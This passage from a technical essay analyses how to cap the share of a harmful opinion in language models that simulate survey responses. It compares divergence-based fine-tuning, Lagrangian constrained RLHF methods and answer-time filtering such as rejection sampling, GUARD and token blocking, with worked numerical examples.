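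H also ends up slightly above the cap under reverse KL, even though both targets are within it. This happens because reverse KL produces a renormalized geometric mean of the targets, which can exceed the cap, unlike an ordinary average. The excess would grow if the two questions had less in common, because the geometric means of the acceptable shares would then add up to less and renormalizing would raise every share more.

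The experiments also show the loss of variety. On the sentiment task, Go and colleagues found that reverse KL produced the highest sentiment scores but was the only divergence that did not improve the other three measures. Its texts also resembled one another more, with an overlap score of 0.70 compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for the alternatives. Each text was more fluent, which suggests that the network learned one part of the target well and neglected the rest. In a model of public opinion, the neglected part could be an acceptable view held by a minority.

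To find out how much of this came from limited capacity, Go and colleagues took a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2. The two networks have the same architecture, so an exact match was possible. Reverse KL again reduced the variety of the texts at first, but this time the network recovered and covered the whole target. Training with forward KL was still slow, and for a while the network moved away from the target in total variation. So the lasting loss of variety under reverse KL does seem to come from limited capacity, while forward KL is slow because of noise, even when the network can match the target exactly.

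For free text, Jensen–Shannon looks like the best starting point. Go and colleagues recommend it as a default because it balanced meeting the requirement with preserving variety in all of their comparisons, and its pseudo-reward for an overrepresented text is bounded. A developer who chooses reverse KL because it pushes harder against H would need to check the rarer acceptable opinions separately, since the model could appear to meet the requirement for H while D disappears.

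A larger network reduces the problem but does not remove it. Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with versions of GPT-2 from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Scores rose steadily with model size, but the divergences still differed and their ranking stayed broadly the same. Go and colleagues expect the same pattern in still larger models.

The 2025 models of Suh and colleagues, which have up to 70 billion parameters, avoid much of the difficulty by answering with letters. The developer can read the probabilities of all five answers at once, and so can compute the gradient exactly without a proposal or weights. This removes the noise that is forward KL's main disadvantage, and forward KL still protects rare acceptable opinions. Replacing the survey's shares with the capped ones would be a small change to their procedure, but it would not make the limit exact. On unseen questions,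 their largest model was still about three times as far from the survey as a second sample of real respondents would be, and a network with errors of that size can easily give H 3% of the time when its target is 1%.

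## Setting the limit through Lagrange multipliers and constrained reinforcement learning

A model trained on a capped target can still exceed the cap, because the loss contains no separate penalty for doing so. Constrained reinforcement learning adds such a penalty and adjusts it during training. The model writes answers, scoring programs rate them for quality and harm, and the penalty for harm rises as long as the average harm is above a limit. Most work of this kind builds on *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai, Pan and colleagues, who wanted a chat assistant to be helpful without being harmful. A model of public opinion has a different purpose, and both the quality reward and the graded harm scores can distort its acceptable opinions.

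### The constrained problem and its solution

Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that a reference model gives to answer *y*, *r*(*y*) the reward for that answer and *c*(*y*) its cost, meaning its harm score. The developer looks for the distribution *q* that maximizes

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_y q(y)\,c(y)\le\tau$$

The KL weight β determines how strongly training holds the model to the reference, and τ is the limit on the average cost. A Lagrange multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, turns the limit into a charge by replacing the reward with *r*(*y*) − λ*c*(*y*). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives the solution for a fixed λ by setting the derivative for each answer's probability to zero:

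$$r(y)-\lambda c(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}+1\right)+\eta=0$$

Here η makes the probabilities add up to one and is the same for every answer. The logarithm of *q*/*p* must therefore equal (*r* − λ*c*)/β plus a constant, which gives

$$q_\lambda(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\lambda c(y))/\beta}$$

The solution is again an exponential tilting, now with a reward in the exponent. It is unique because any other distribution *q* scores worse on the penalized objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from the solution.

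Raising λ never increases the average cost of the tilted distribution, because that average falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β. If the limit already holds at λ = 0, the developer leaves λ at 0. Otherwise, the developer raises λ until the average cost equals τ.

For the survey question, suppose the reference model matches the survey, there is no reward, and the cost is 1 for H and 0 for every other answer. The average cost is then the probability of H, so a limit of 0.01 caps H at 1%. The probabilities of all the acceptable answers are multiplied by the same factor, which is proportional rescaling. The ratio λ/β replaces the fixed penalty in the earlier calculation and must equal 2.60, so the multiplier λ is 0.26 when the KL weight β is 0.1. Doubling β doubles λ and leaves the shares unchanged.

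Korbak and colleagues observe that ordinary reward maximization cannot express a requirement on a whole distribution, because it computes the reward for one text at a time. The multiplier gets around this by making the penalty in each text's score depend on how often harmful texts occur among all the others.

### How a reward changes the acceptable opinions

Suppose a reward model scores A 0.1 higher than the other four answers. The cap on H still holds, but the higher score multiplies A's probability relative to B, C and D by *e*^(0.1/β), where β is the KL weight. If β is 0.1, that factor is *e*, or about 2.72, and A goes from five times as common as D to 13.6 times as common.

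| Rule | A | B | C | D | H | Ratio of A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% cap, no reward | 45% | 27% | 18% | 9% | 1% | 5 |
| Extra reward of 0.1 for A, KL weight 1 | 47.5% | 25.8% | 17.2% | 8.6% | 1% | 5.5 |
| The same, KL weight 0.1 | 68.7% | 15.2% | 10.1% | 5.1% | 1% | 13.6 |
| The same, KL weight 0.05 | 85.2% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 1% | 36.9 |

A gap of 0.1 is tiny for a real reward model. Developers usually train these models on comparisons between pairs of answers, using a formula in which an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*g*)), where *g* is the gap. A gap of 0.1 gives a probability of 52.5%, so at a KL weight of 0.1, annotators who are almost evenly split between A and D can nearly triple the ratio of A to D. If 73% preferred A, the gap would be 1, and A would become about 110,000 times as common as D at the same KL weight. Dai and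 colleagues use a KL weight of 0.1, as does *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*.

Rewarding only the quality of the writing and checking that every opinion has the same average reward isn't enough to avoid this in free text. Suppose every text that states A has a reward of 0, while half of the texts that state D have +0.2 and half have −0.2, so the averages are equal. At a KL weight of 0.1, training multiplies the probability of the good D texts by 7.39 and of the poor ones by 0.14, relative to the A texts. Overall, D becomes 3.76 times as likely relative to A, so A falls from five times as common as D to 1.3 times as common. When average rewards are equal, the opinion whose wordings vary more in quality gains probability.

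The simplest solution is to leave the reward out. A developer who needs one, for instance to keep the texts readable, can limit the share of each opinion as well as the share of H. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) sets up the problem with any number of minimum requirements, each with its own multiplier. Minimum shares of 45%, 27%, 18% and 9% for the acceptable opinions leave at most 1% for H. The reward can then affect how an opinion is worded, but it can change each opinion's share by no more than one percentage point.

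### Updating the model and the multiplier in turn

For free text nobody can add up the tilted probabilities, so training alternates between two steps. In the first, the model's weights move a little way towards answers with a higher reward minus λ times the cost. In the second, the developer estimates the average cost from sampled answers and changes the multiplier in proportion to the excess, with a step size of η:

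$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\text{average cost}-\tau)\bigr)$$

The next table tracks the survey question as the multiplier λ changes, starting from λ = 0, with no reward and a KL weight of 0.1. We assume that the model reaches the exact tilted distribution before each change of λ.

| Updates so far | λ with step size 1 | H | λ with step size 10 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 0 | 12% |
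| 1 | 0.11 | 4.3% | 1.10 | below 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 3.1% | 1.00 | below 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 2.0% | 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 1.4% | 0.28 | 0.8% |

The small step leaves H above the cap for a long time. The large step nearly eliminates H and then takes about nine updates to bring it back, because the multiplier rises faster than it falls. A model that gives H 12% of the time exceeds the limit by 0.11, but a model that never gives H is only 0.01 below it. With a step size above about 20, the multiplier would not settle. In this idealized case, the acceptable opinions keep their proportions throughout, so stopping too early or too late changes only the share of H.

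Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of the multiplier instead, so the multiplier can't become negative. They add α × λ × excess to the logarithm, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images as input, keeps the same rule. Dai and colleagues set α to 0.04 in the later training rounds and started the multiplier at 1 in the last one. These settings suit costs of several units, but not a yes-or-no cost with a 1% cap. With a KL weight of 0.1, the multiplier would need more than 7,000 updates to fall from 1 to 0.26, and for most of that time the model would hardly ever give H.

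Their program also divides the objective by 1 + λ and splits the KL term between reward and cost. The effective KL weight is therefore β(1 + λ)/2, which is 0.05 at λ = 0 and 0.1 at λ = 1. With a reward of 0.1 for A, the ideal ratio of A to D would drop from 36.9 to 13.6 as the multiplier rose from 0 to 1. In this version, raising the multiplier to suppress harmful answers also changes the balance among acceptable ones, unless the developer removes the reward.

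### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and then to rank answers to the same question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. They also fitted the cost model to the safety labels, so that a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

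They then trained Alpaca-7B, an open chat model, in three rounds. Between rounds they wrote new questions designed to provoke harmful answers. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. On their test questions, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People comparing the answers also rated the final model more helpful than the original.

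Dai and colleagues compared one round of this training with seven fixed penalties, weighted from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier. This supports adjusting the multiplier in practice, but the theory doesn't predict such a large difference, because in the ideal case a fixed penalty equal to the final multiplier leads to the same model. The advantage must come from the course of the training or from differences in how the program weights the KL term, unless there was a good fixed weight that the researchers didn't try.

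Their cost model would be a poor starting point for a survey simulator. One of the 14 categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", which could cover all five answers to the survey question. The last round's cost model also classified only 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. If it erred equally often on safe and unsafe answers, it would flag 14% of acceptable answers. Training could then meet a 1% cap on flagged answers only by avoiding the acceptable views that the cost model tends to misjudge.

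### A limit on average cost is not a cap on probability

Limiting the average harm score doesn't determine the probability of harmful answers, although Dai and colleagues describe their threshold as a way to control it. Peng and colleagues found that very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers score −1 and 10% score +5, the average is −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful.

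With the same costs on the survey question, −1 for each acceptable answer and +5 for H, the survey answers have an average cost of −0.28. This is already below the limit of zero, so the multiplier stays at zero and training leaves H at 12%. H could rise to one sixth (16.7%) before the average cost reached zero.

When costs take only two values, the developer can convert the cap into a threshold. A 1% share of H corresponds to an average of 0.05 − 0.99 = −0.94. Real cost models give a continuous range of scores, and then no single conversion exists. If every answer costs at least −*m* and every harmful one at least *k*, the most that a limit of τ guarantees is

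$$\text{harmful share}\le\frac{\tau+m}{k+m}$$

Suppose the cost model scores the safest possible answer at −10 and a barely harmful one just above zero. A limit of −3 on the average score, as in the later rounds of *Safe RLHF*, guarantees only that no more than 70% of answers are harmful. The actual share may be far lower, as it was in the experiment.

Training can also lower the average cost without changing H. With H at 12% and a cost of 5 for each harmful answer, the average would reach −3 if the acceptable answers became so bland or so full of disclaimers that their cost fell from −1 to −4.1.

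### Costs that make the limit a cap

With a yes-or-no cost, the limit caps the share of harmful answers, but measuring and training are difficult when those answers are rare. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* uses a window of 128 recent answers in its adjustable version. If a model gives H 1% of the time, there is a 28% chance that 128 answers contain no H, and the standard error of the estimated share is 0.9 percentage points, so the multiplier would mostly follow sampling noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points takes about 9,900 answers to the question.

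Lettered questions avoid this noise. For free text, averaging over more answers and changing the multiplier less often should help, but the training signal may still be weak. When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with the raw scores of a safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less. They conclude that the rankings guide the direction of training, while the labels help to set the balance. Raw scores are not yes-or-no costs, but the result suggests that labels alone give a poorer signal.

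Peng and colleagues' fix is a compromise that counts only positive costs. Every acceptable answer then has a cost of zero and keeps its proportion to the others, while training still distinguishes mild from severe harm. However, the fix limits severity multiplied by frequency, so the developer still has to check the share of harmful answers separately. For example, a limit of 0.05 on the average cost allows 1% of answers with a cost of 5 or 5% with a cost of 1.

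Another approach limits the worst part of the cost distribution. Requiring 99% of answers to cost zero or less is the same as setting a 1% cap. Requiring the worst 1% of answers to have an average cost of zero or less is stricter. With costs of −1 and +5, it allows H only 0.17% of the time, because the other answers in that worst 1% have to offset it.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* mentions stricter methods, including HC-RLHF and RAD. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, which protects against errors from a finite sample. But if the limit applies to an average of graded costs, the developer only becomes more confident about that average, when the limit should be on the harmful share. RAD requires the distribution of costs to be at least as good throughout as a second distribution. A yes-or-no cost has only two values, so this comparison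 reduces to a maximum on the harmful share. Both methods would therefore be most useful here with a yes-or-no cost.

The convergence theorems for these methods assume that some model has an average cost strictly below the cap. A yes-or-no cost cannot average less than zero, so the theorems do not cover a total ban, which sets the cap at zero. This is another reason to impose a ban by deleting H from the target.

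### A guarantee that holds only on average

*Safe RLHF* requires a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself, and its authors prove nothing about the result. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* reduces the number of trained models to two and adds a guarantee. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The method rearranges the formula for the tilted distribution:

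$$c(y)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right)+\text{constant}$$

The first model, trained on pairs ranked for helpfulness, supplies the differences in reward. The developer then trains the second model on pairs ranked for harm until this formula gives the more harmful answer the higher cost. Between rounds, the developer estimates the average cost and updates λ as before.

According to the theorem, the shortfall in reward and the excess in cost both shrink towards zero with more rounds, more cost estimates and more preference data, provided that the data cover the relevant answers well. The error from a limited number of rounds falls with the square root of that number, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Another part of the bound grows with the number of possible questions times the number of possible answers. This product is manageable for a multiple-choice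 questionnaire but enormous for free text.

The guarantee also applies to a model drawn at random from all the rounds. Suppose the cap is 1%, and half of the saved models never give H while the other half give it 2% of the time. The average meets the cap, but a developer who releases one of these models at random has a 50% chance of releasing one that gives H at twice the cap.

The experiments did not test the full procedure. One version kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes it a penalty. The other started from the model trained with λ = 2 and adjusted the multiplier for 20 training steps, which took less than an hour. The multiplier first rose, because the cost was above the limit, and then fell. The final results depended heavily on the limit:

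| Limit on average cost | Average cost afterwards | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | 3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

Raising the limit by 0.1, from 1.4 to 1.5, raised the average cost by 7 points. The cost model used to score the results was different from the one used in training, so the average could end up far from the limit. The paper uses 1.495 as a good compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness, so the threshold served as a tuning control and did not guarantee users any particular level of harm. With λ fixed at 3, the model had an average cost of −10.6 and a helpfulness score of 0.1 under the same scoring models. Both scores are better than those of three of the four models trained with an adjusted multiplier, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that adjusting the multiplier improves performance.

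### Multipliers that oscillate

Users receive the final model, so an average over earlier ones is of little use to them. Li and colleagues explain why the last model can be bad even when the average is good. Suppose we change a number *x* to raise the product *xy* and a number *y* to lower it. The solution is zero for both, but if both change at the same time with a step size of 0.6, each step takes them 17% further from it in a widening spiral. A model and its multiplier can behave similarly. The multiplier rises while harm is too common, harm drops, the multiplier then falls, and harm returns.

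Their remedy, called an optimistic update, uses the change in the excess to anticipate the next one. In the language-model experiment, they replace the current excess with twice its value minus the previous value. If H falls from 12% to 4.3%, the excess goes from 0.11 to 0.033, and the corrected value is −0.043. The multiplier starts to fall while H is still above the cap, which helps to prevent an overshoot. (With a step size so small that no overshoot threatens, the correction merely slows the approach.)

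They demonstrate the effect on a problem with a true probability cap. One of two possible answers has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. The reference model gives the rewarded answer 30% of the time, and the cap is also 30%. Without the cap, a KL weight of 0.05 would make the rewarded answer almost certain. At the solution, a multiplier of 1 exactly cancels the reward, and the model stays at 30%. Ordinary updates oscillated without converging, while optimistic updates reached the solution.

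Li and colleagues prove that the last model converges at a geometric rate if training can choose any distribution. For a real network, they prove only that it comes within a distance of the solution that depends on the errors in each update. This bound guarantees a 1% cap only if that distance is small compared with 1%.

They also trained Alpaca-7B with both optimistic and ordinary updates. The optimistic model met the limit on average cost and scored higher on helpfulness and safety, whereas the ordinary one became less safe. They had chosen large steps to make the ordinary method unstable. The learning rate was about five times the one in *Safe RLHF*, and the multiplier's step size was more than twelve times as large. The experiment therefore shows that optimistic updates can work with large steps, but a developer who uses small steps may gain little from them.

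### Caps that no multiplier can reach

A cap can fail even if the multiplier converges. When training can choose any distribution, any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed, and this guarantees that some multiplier leads to the best model within the cap. Networks lack this property because averaging two networks' weights does not average their answers.

An invented example shows the consequence. Suppose a network can end up in only three states, and the objective is the reward minus the KL term, so that higher is better:

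| State of the network | H | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3% | −0.05 |
| At the cap | 1% | −0.20 |
| Strict | 0.2% | −0.24 |

The state with H at 1% is the best one that satisfies the cap. But training with a multiplier maximizes the objective minus λ times the share of H. This selects the loose state, with H at 3%, when λ is below 6.8, and the strict state, with H at 0.2%, when λ is above it. No value of λ selects the state at the cap. The best value according to the multiplier calculation is −0.186, while the best the network can achieve within the cap is −0.20, a difference called a duality gap. In training, the multiplier would move up and down around 6.8 and the network would switch between the loose and strict states. The share of H would average near 1%, although no single model would have that share.

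*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* leaves real networks to future work. It cites CAID, a 2025 method whose analysis of the gap assumes a bound on how far the network falls short of an unrestricted distribution. Large networks have many more than three states, so the jumps are probably smaller than in this example. A developer can also save models throughout training, measure H in each, and release the best one that satisfies the cap, without relying on the multiplier to find it.

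### Finding the multiplier without training the model

Since the average cost can only fall as λ rises, a developer can search for the right multiplier using answers from an untrained reference model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does this with a method called LARA. The researchers drew 20 answers to each of 2,000 questions and reweighted them by *e*^((*r* − λ*c*)/β). They then repeatedly halved the search range for λ until the weighted average cost met the limit. To allow for sampling error, they reran the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used a λ near the top of the resulting values.

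With the multiplier fixed, the model writes 20 answers to each new question, and the program returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. For the language model Llama-3.2-3B, tightening the limit had these effects:

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
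| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

The multiplier rises steeply as the limit approaches the lowest cost achievable by selecting from the model's own answers. The researchers set the limit at −4 for Llama and at +0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because the original Qwen model had higher costs. A positive average cost means a typical answer may lie on the unsafe side of the boundary, so the same procedure allowed very different levels of harm in the two models.

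According to separate reward and cost models, LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, though *Safe RLHF* did better. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, the multiplier made almost no difference. The researchers note that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, and infer that it merges the two into one impression of quality. That is plausible, but much of the improvement may also appear only when the answers are scored by models like the ones that guided the selection.

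The paper also proves that the estimated multiplier approaches the right one as the numbers of questions and answers grow, but the error bound is too loose to be useful. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, multipliers up to 2 and a KL weight of 0.1, the bound contains a factor of *e*^120, or about 10^52, and 20 answers per question are far too few to offset that.

For a model of public opinion, choosing the highest-scoring answer is a more serious problem. The paper treats the multiplier as exact for methods that select whole answers, but the formula describes a random draw from the tilted distribution, not a choice of the best of 20 answers. If A has an extra reward of 0.1, the program returns A whenever at least one of the 20 answers states it, which happens 99.996% of the time. The tilted distribution would return A only 68.7% of the time. With no reward and a yes-or-no cost, any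 positive multiplier eliminates H almost completely, because H can win only if all 20 answers state it. A multiplier of zero leaves H at 12%, so no setting gives 1%. Drawing one of the 20 answers at random, with the weights from the calibration, would come much closer to both the cap and the proportions of the acceptable opinions.

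## Enforcing the limit when the model answers

A developer can enforce the cap exactly by checking each finished answer before anyone sees it, discarding most of the harmful ones and drawing again. On survey-style questions, this takes few extra draws and keeps the model's relative proportions of acceptable opinions. Training on a capped target or using a Lagrange multiplier does not guarantee that the released model stays within the cap.

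### Why training never reaches zero

A language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises *e* to each score and divides by the sum. Since *e* raised to any finite number is positive, every token has a probability above zero. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out that fine-tuning can therefore make a text rarer but never eliminate it.

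Letting the network give some tokens a probability of exactly zero does not solve the problem in general. Let *a* be the original model and *b* a test that every finished text either passes or fails. The ideal distribution *g* keeps the texts that pass, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. Kim and colleagues prove that for some *a* and *b* that are quick to compute, no quick model that writes token by token has the distribution *g*. "Quick" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the text. The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely accepted conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

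The proof uses 3SAT logic puzzles, which list conditions on yes-or-no variables. A solution is a setting of the variables that meets every condition. The model *a* writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and gives every such pair some probability. The test *b* quickly checks the solution. If a quick model had the distribution *g*, it would give a puzzle's text a positive probability only if the puzzle has a solution, because otherwise no text that begins with the puzzle could pass the test. Anyone could then quickly find out whether a puzzle is solvable by feeding it to the model and multiplying the token probabilities, which would contradict the assumption.

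The theorem shows that hard cases exist, but it doesn't show that banning H is one of them. Still, Kim and colleagues know of no exact token-by-token method for a neural network, even when the ban covers a single word. They conclude that a strict guarantee needs a check when the model answers.

### Discarding harmful draws

The simplest check for a cap of zero is rejection sampling, in which the system draws answers until one is acceptable and returns that one. On the survey question, each draw is A 40% of the time, and the system redraws 12% of the time. The share of A is therefore 0.40 × (1 + 0.12 + 0.12² + …) = 0.40/0.88 = 45.5%. B, C and D grow by the same factor, which is proportional rescaling. The system returns the first acceptable answer and not the highest-scoring one, as LARA does, so it favors no acceptable opinion over another.

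A cap above zero needs one change. If a system accepts each text *y* with probability *r*(*y*), the accepted texts follow the original distribution multiplied by *r*(*y*) and renormalized. Kim and colleagues use this standard result with acceptance probabilities of 0 and 1, but it holds for values in between. The developer accepts every acceptable answer and keeps a harmful one with probability

$$r=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{h\,(1-c)}$$

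where *h* is the model's harmful share and *c* is the cap. For the survey question, *r* is 1/13.5. The system accepts 0.88 + 0.12/13.5 = 88.9% of draws, and H makes up 0.0089/0.889 = 1% of the answers it returns. The final shares are 45%, 27%, 18%, 9% and 1%, the same as in the ideal capped distribution.

The developer has to calculate *r* for each question, because using 1/13.5 everywhere would turn the cap back into a fixed penalty.

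| Harmful share in the model | Harmful draws kept | All draws accepted | Average draws per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 66 | 60.6% | 1.65 |
| 12% | 1 in 13.5 | 88.9% | 1.13 |
| 3% | 1 in 3.1 | 98.0% | 1.02 |
| 0.5% | all | 100% | 1 |

These values depend on the model's own harmful share, not the survey's. If the model gives H 20% of the time and the developer assumes 12%, H ends up at 1.8%. The developer can read the share directly for lettered answers, but must estimate it from samples for free text. A sample of 2,000 texts with 12% harmful gives a 95% range that extends to about 13.4%. If the developer calculates *r* from that upper figure, they keep one harmful draw in 15.3, and H comes out at 0.88% if the true share is 12%. This margin barely affects the other opinions.

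Another procedure keeps H at exactly 1% without an estimate of the model's harmful share. Before each answer, the system decides at random whether the answer will be harmful, with a 1% probability that it will, and then draws until it gets an answer of the chosen kind. If the model's harmful share is 12%, this takes an average of 0.99/0.88 + 0.01/0.12 = 1.21 draws. However, the procedure raises H on questions where the model gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time, so the developer still needs a rough idea of the share.

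If the model generates people as well as answers, the result also depends on whether the system redraws both or only the answer. Redrawing both has the same effect as a cap on the total, which shrank the group in the earlier example from 30% of the public to 24.4%. Redrawing only the answer leaves the group at 30%. To hold H at 1% in both parts of the public, the system must then keep one harmful draw in 42 within the group and one in 4.4 elsewhere.

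All these guarantees are relative to the harm detector, since the system returns any harmful answer that the detector misses.

### GUARD and the closeness of the result

Rejection sampling becomes expensive when a model rarely passes the test. Kim and colleagues deal with this in a method called GUARD, which first trains a second model *a*′ to pass more often and then applies rejection sampling to *a*′. The filtered output *g*′ always passes, but it equals the ideal distribution *g* only if *a*′ gives the passing texts the right proportions. An identity separates the two sources of error:

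$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,a')=\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g')-\ln(\text{acceptance rate of }a')$$

The left side is the forward KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the trained model. The first term on the right is the distortion that remains after filtering, and the second measures how many draws the system wastes. Neither term can be negative, so training that reduces the left side lowers the upper limit on both.

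Suppose that training for a cap of zero has reduced H to 3% and left the acceptable answers at 48.5%, 24.25%, 19.4% and 4.85%. Discarding H raises these to 50%, 25%, 20% and 5%, whereas the ideal shares are 45.5%, 27.3%, 18.2% and 9.1%. The divergence on the left side is 0.0479. The filter removes the 0.0305 that comes from H, but not the 0.0174 that comes from the wrong proportions among the acceptable answers. The output then meets the cap, but D has little more than half its ideal share.

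A developer who knows the shares of all five opinions can correct this at answer time too, by accepting each opinion with a probability proportional to its target share divided by its share in the model. D is the most underrepresented, so the system accepts D every time, A and C half the time, B 60% of the time and H 18% of the time. The output then has exactly the capped shares of 45%, 27%, 18%, 9% and 1%. The system accepts 54% of draws, so each answer takes 1.86 draws on average. In free text, this also requires a classifier that identifies each opinion, not just the harmful one.

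Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two requirements that the original models rarely met. In the first, Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, had to write 30 tokens containing the string "amazing". It did so in 0.23% of draws. The researchers first trained it on passing texts generated with a prompt that asked for the word, then continued training with distributional policy gradient, which Khalifa and colleagues had used for energy-based targets. After training, 41.6% of draws passed.

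In the second experiment, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories received two gloomy opening sentences and had to end the story happily, with a score above 0.98 from a sentiment classifier. The share of outputs that passed rose from 0.005 to 0.306. In both experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's passing texts stopped improving early and ended further from the ideal distribution than this training did.

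In the "amazing" experiment, the filtered output still diverged from the ideal distribution by 0.633, so a typical text from the ideal distribution had roughly half its proper probability (*e*^(−0.633) = 0.53). Kim and colleagues describe this distortion as minimal, and it is small compared with the alternatives they tried, but a developer could not assume that a rare opinion would keep its proper probability.

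Using only prompting and the same filter took fewer resources but produced a much narrower range of texts. The next table compares samples within each set, so higher numbers mean more repetition.

| Measure of repetition | Ideal distribution | GUARD after training | Prompt and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" texts, shared five-word runs | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.156 |
| "Amazing" texts, similarity of meaning | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 |
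| Stories, shared five-word runs | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.554 |
| Stories, similarity of meaning | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.956 |

The prompted model also tended to use "amazing" near the start of the text, and its stories turned cheerful too soon. A prompt such as "do not express prejudice" could change a model of public opinion in a similar way. Fewer draws would be rejected, but the prompt might also change which acceptable opinions the model gives and how it words them, and the filter would not correct those changes.

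Most opinion questions need neither the prompt nor the extra training. Kim and colleagues note that rejection sampling is enough if the original model's answers pass often enough. A model fitted to the survey gives an acceptable answer 88% of the time, and even a question with a harmful share of 90% would take only about ten draws per answer.

### Blocking tokens

When the answer is a single letter, the system can avoid repeated draws by setting the probability of H to zero and renormalizing, which gives exactly the same result as rejection sampling. For a 1% cap, it instead divides H's probability by 13.5 before renormalizing.

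Developers often enforce rules on longer texts in the same way, by removing forbidden tokens at every step and renormalizing what is left. The output obeys the rule, but its distribution can be badly wrong. Suppose a model uses two openings equally often, and 80% of texts with the first turn out harmful, compared with 10% of texts with the second. Acceptable texts with the first opening then make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of all texts, and acceptable texts with the second make up 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Correctly conditioning on acceptability therefore gives the first opening a probability of 0.10/0.55 ≈ 18%. Token blocking leaves it at 50%, because neither opening is itself forbidden. The system blocks tokens only when a text is about to become harmful, which is too late to change the opening.

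In a model of public opinion, this error can favor the acceptable opinion closest to the harmful one. Suppose everyone who holds D or H begins with "I have nothing against them, but", and nobody else does. These texts make up 20% of the total, and three fifths of them go on to state H. If the system blocks the words that lead to H, all of these texts end up stating D. The shares become A 40%, B 24%, C 16% and D 20%, although D should have 9.1%. Minimizing earth mover's distance would give the same result, because it also moves all of H's probability to D.

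*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule. Let α be the share of probability that remains permitted at a given step. Blocking divides each permitted text's original probability by the product of the α values along its way:

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}$$

The texts that state D pass one point where only 40% of the probability is permitted, so they become 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely. Texts that never come near a forbidden continuation do not become more likely. The distortion accumulates, so the likelihood of a long answer that repeatedly approaches the harmful view without stating it increases by the largest factor.

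The error can be large in simple artificial cases. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes five random binary digits under the rule that a string beginning with 0 must be all zeros. The rule permits 17 strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Blocking gives the string of zeros a probability of 1/2, because the model starts with 0 half the time and can then write only zeros. Kim and colleagues tested the opposite intervention, forcing "amazing" into the last position if it had not appeared earlier. This produced a divergence of 6.06 from the ideal distribution, almost ten times that of GUARD.

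Blocking also requires a list of forbidden words or patterns, and people can express prejudice without any of them. In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) blocked a list of slurs and swear words in the open model Llama3-8B. They measured the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, according to a widely used automatic scorer. Blocking the words reduced this share from 14.3% to 12.5%. Their method, which considers the whole sentence when avoiding a word, reduced it to 11.0%, so most of the toxicity remained in both cases.

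### Estimating where a text is heading

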